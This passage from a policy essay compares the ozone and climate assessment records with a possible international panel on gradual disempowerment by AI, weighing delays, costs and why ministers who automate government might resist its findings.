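The United States also has a law, the Global Change Research Act of 1990, that requires the government to assess the effects of climate change at least every four years. The first National Climate Assessment appeared in 2000. According to the National Research Council, the legal mandate helped win support for it among federal agencies, but they had to pay for it from existing budgets, and some of its teams received too little money or received it late. The George W. Bush administration missed the next deadline and published another assessment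 in 2008 only after campaigners sued.

In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 people who had volunteered to write the sixth assessment. By July the official website that held the earlier assessments had gone offline, though Congress had not changed the law.

The British committee is better protected than the American assessment. It is a separate body with its own members, so a minister could silence it openly only by going to Parliament, but could quietly cut its budget or appoint compliant members. Federal agencies organised the American assessment, so the White House could order them to stop. The American law also did not require anyone to act on the findings. A president who ignored an assessment broke no rule, and few officials outside the scientific agencies had a reason to defend the next one.

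### How long it takes

Even when assessment leads to action, it can take a long time. The fourth premise of the case for a panel is that those with power will respond before the harm is irreversible. The ozone and climate records suggest what to expect of an international response:

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Early scientific warning | 1974 | 1979 |
| Governments agree on binding limits | 1987 | 1997 |
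| The limits begin to apply | 1989 | 2008 |
| Total delay | 15 years | 29 years |

The length of the climate delay depends on the starting date. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, but Sunstein traces the risk to an 1896 paper, which would make the delay 112 years. Kyoto's limits also did not apply to the United States, China or India.

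Counting from Kulveit and co-authors' January 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, binding limits would begin to apply in 2040 if they took as long as the limits for ozone did, and in 2054 if they took as long as those for climate. ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users in less than three years. That comparison somewhat overstates the urgency, because asking a chatbot for a recipe does not transfer any power over a government. A welfare office that wants to automate its decisions has to buy a system, connect it to old databases, retrain its staff and perhaps change the law. Nobody knows whether it will take five years or thirty for institutions to do this widely.

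National action can be much faster than a treaty. The United States banned most CFC spray cans four years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Its regulators already had the necessary powers, and few people would miss the product. A government could likewise set conditions on its own purchases of AI without a treaty or even a new law.

The premise fails if governments wait to negotiate until a panel establishes that people are losing influence. Because of the evidence dilemma, that finding alone could take most of a decade. The premise is more plausible if governments act early on weaker evidence, as they did when they signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole. But they were more willing to act on uncertain science in that case because the cuts looked cheap.

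### When those who must act also gain

On most of the points that made ozone easy, gradual disempowerment looks more like climate change or worse:

| | Ozone | Climate | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | Low | High | Probably high where competitors automate |
| Substitutes | Companies could develop them quickly | Costly in the 1990s, much cheaper now | AI that leaves people in control may be slower and dearer |
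| Sources | A few manufacturers | Nearly everyone | A few developers, but countless users |
| Visible harm | Skin cancer, the ozone hole | Heatwaves and floods, which also have other causes | Little, and users are often satisfied |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade restrictions | None under Kyoto | None |

Governments controlled CFCs largely by controlling the companies that made them. AI also has a small number of leading developers, but rules would have to cover the courts, ministries and firms that buy the systems as well, because the harm depends on how a system is used. A CFC molecule destroys ozone whoever releases it. An AI system that drafts letters for a judge may not reduce the public's influence at all, while the same system could reduce it greatly if it decided the cases. Limits on developers would affect both uses alike. The trade restrictions used for CFCs would also be hard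 to copy, because customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but nobody can tell at the border whether a person or a machine set the terms of an insurance policy.

A panel would also struggle to meet the tests of relevance, credibility and fairness. Few ministers now face a decision that requires an estimate of human influence, and little research exists to make such an estimate credible. Governments that do not want their citizens to have much influence will call any attempt to measure it unfair. They could be right if the panel treated Western elections as the only way people can affect what a state does.

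The problem may be easier than climate change in one respect. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, whereas most of the benefit of keeping courts and welfare offices responsive to a country's own people stays at home. A country could therefore gain by acting alone, as the United States did with CFCs, unless its firms and army then fall behind those of less careful rivals.

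Action that benefits a country does not necessarily benefit the people who run it. Reagan had skin cancers removed from his nose in 1985 and 1987, and limits on CFCs did not reduce his power as president. A minister who delegates decisions to AI, by contrast, gets a cheaper administration, with fewer officials who might object, leak or go on strike. The executives who sell the systems gain income and influence. A panel reporting that ordinary people were losing their say would be asking these ministers and executives to give up an advantage, and more accurate findings would show them more clearly what they stood to lose.

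A panel might therefore have more success with parliaments, courts, trade unions and opposition parties, which have more to lose from an executive that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. In Britain, the Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament as well as to ministers, and outside campaigners took the government to court. Even these allies may be unreliable, since an opposition party that expects to win the next election would inherit the automated ministries.
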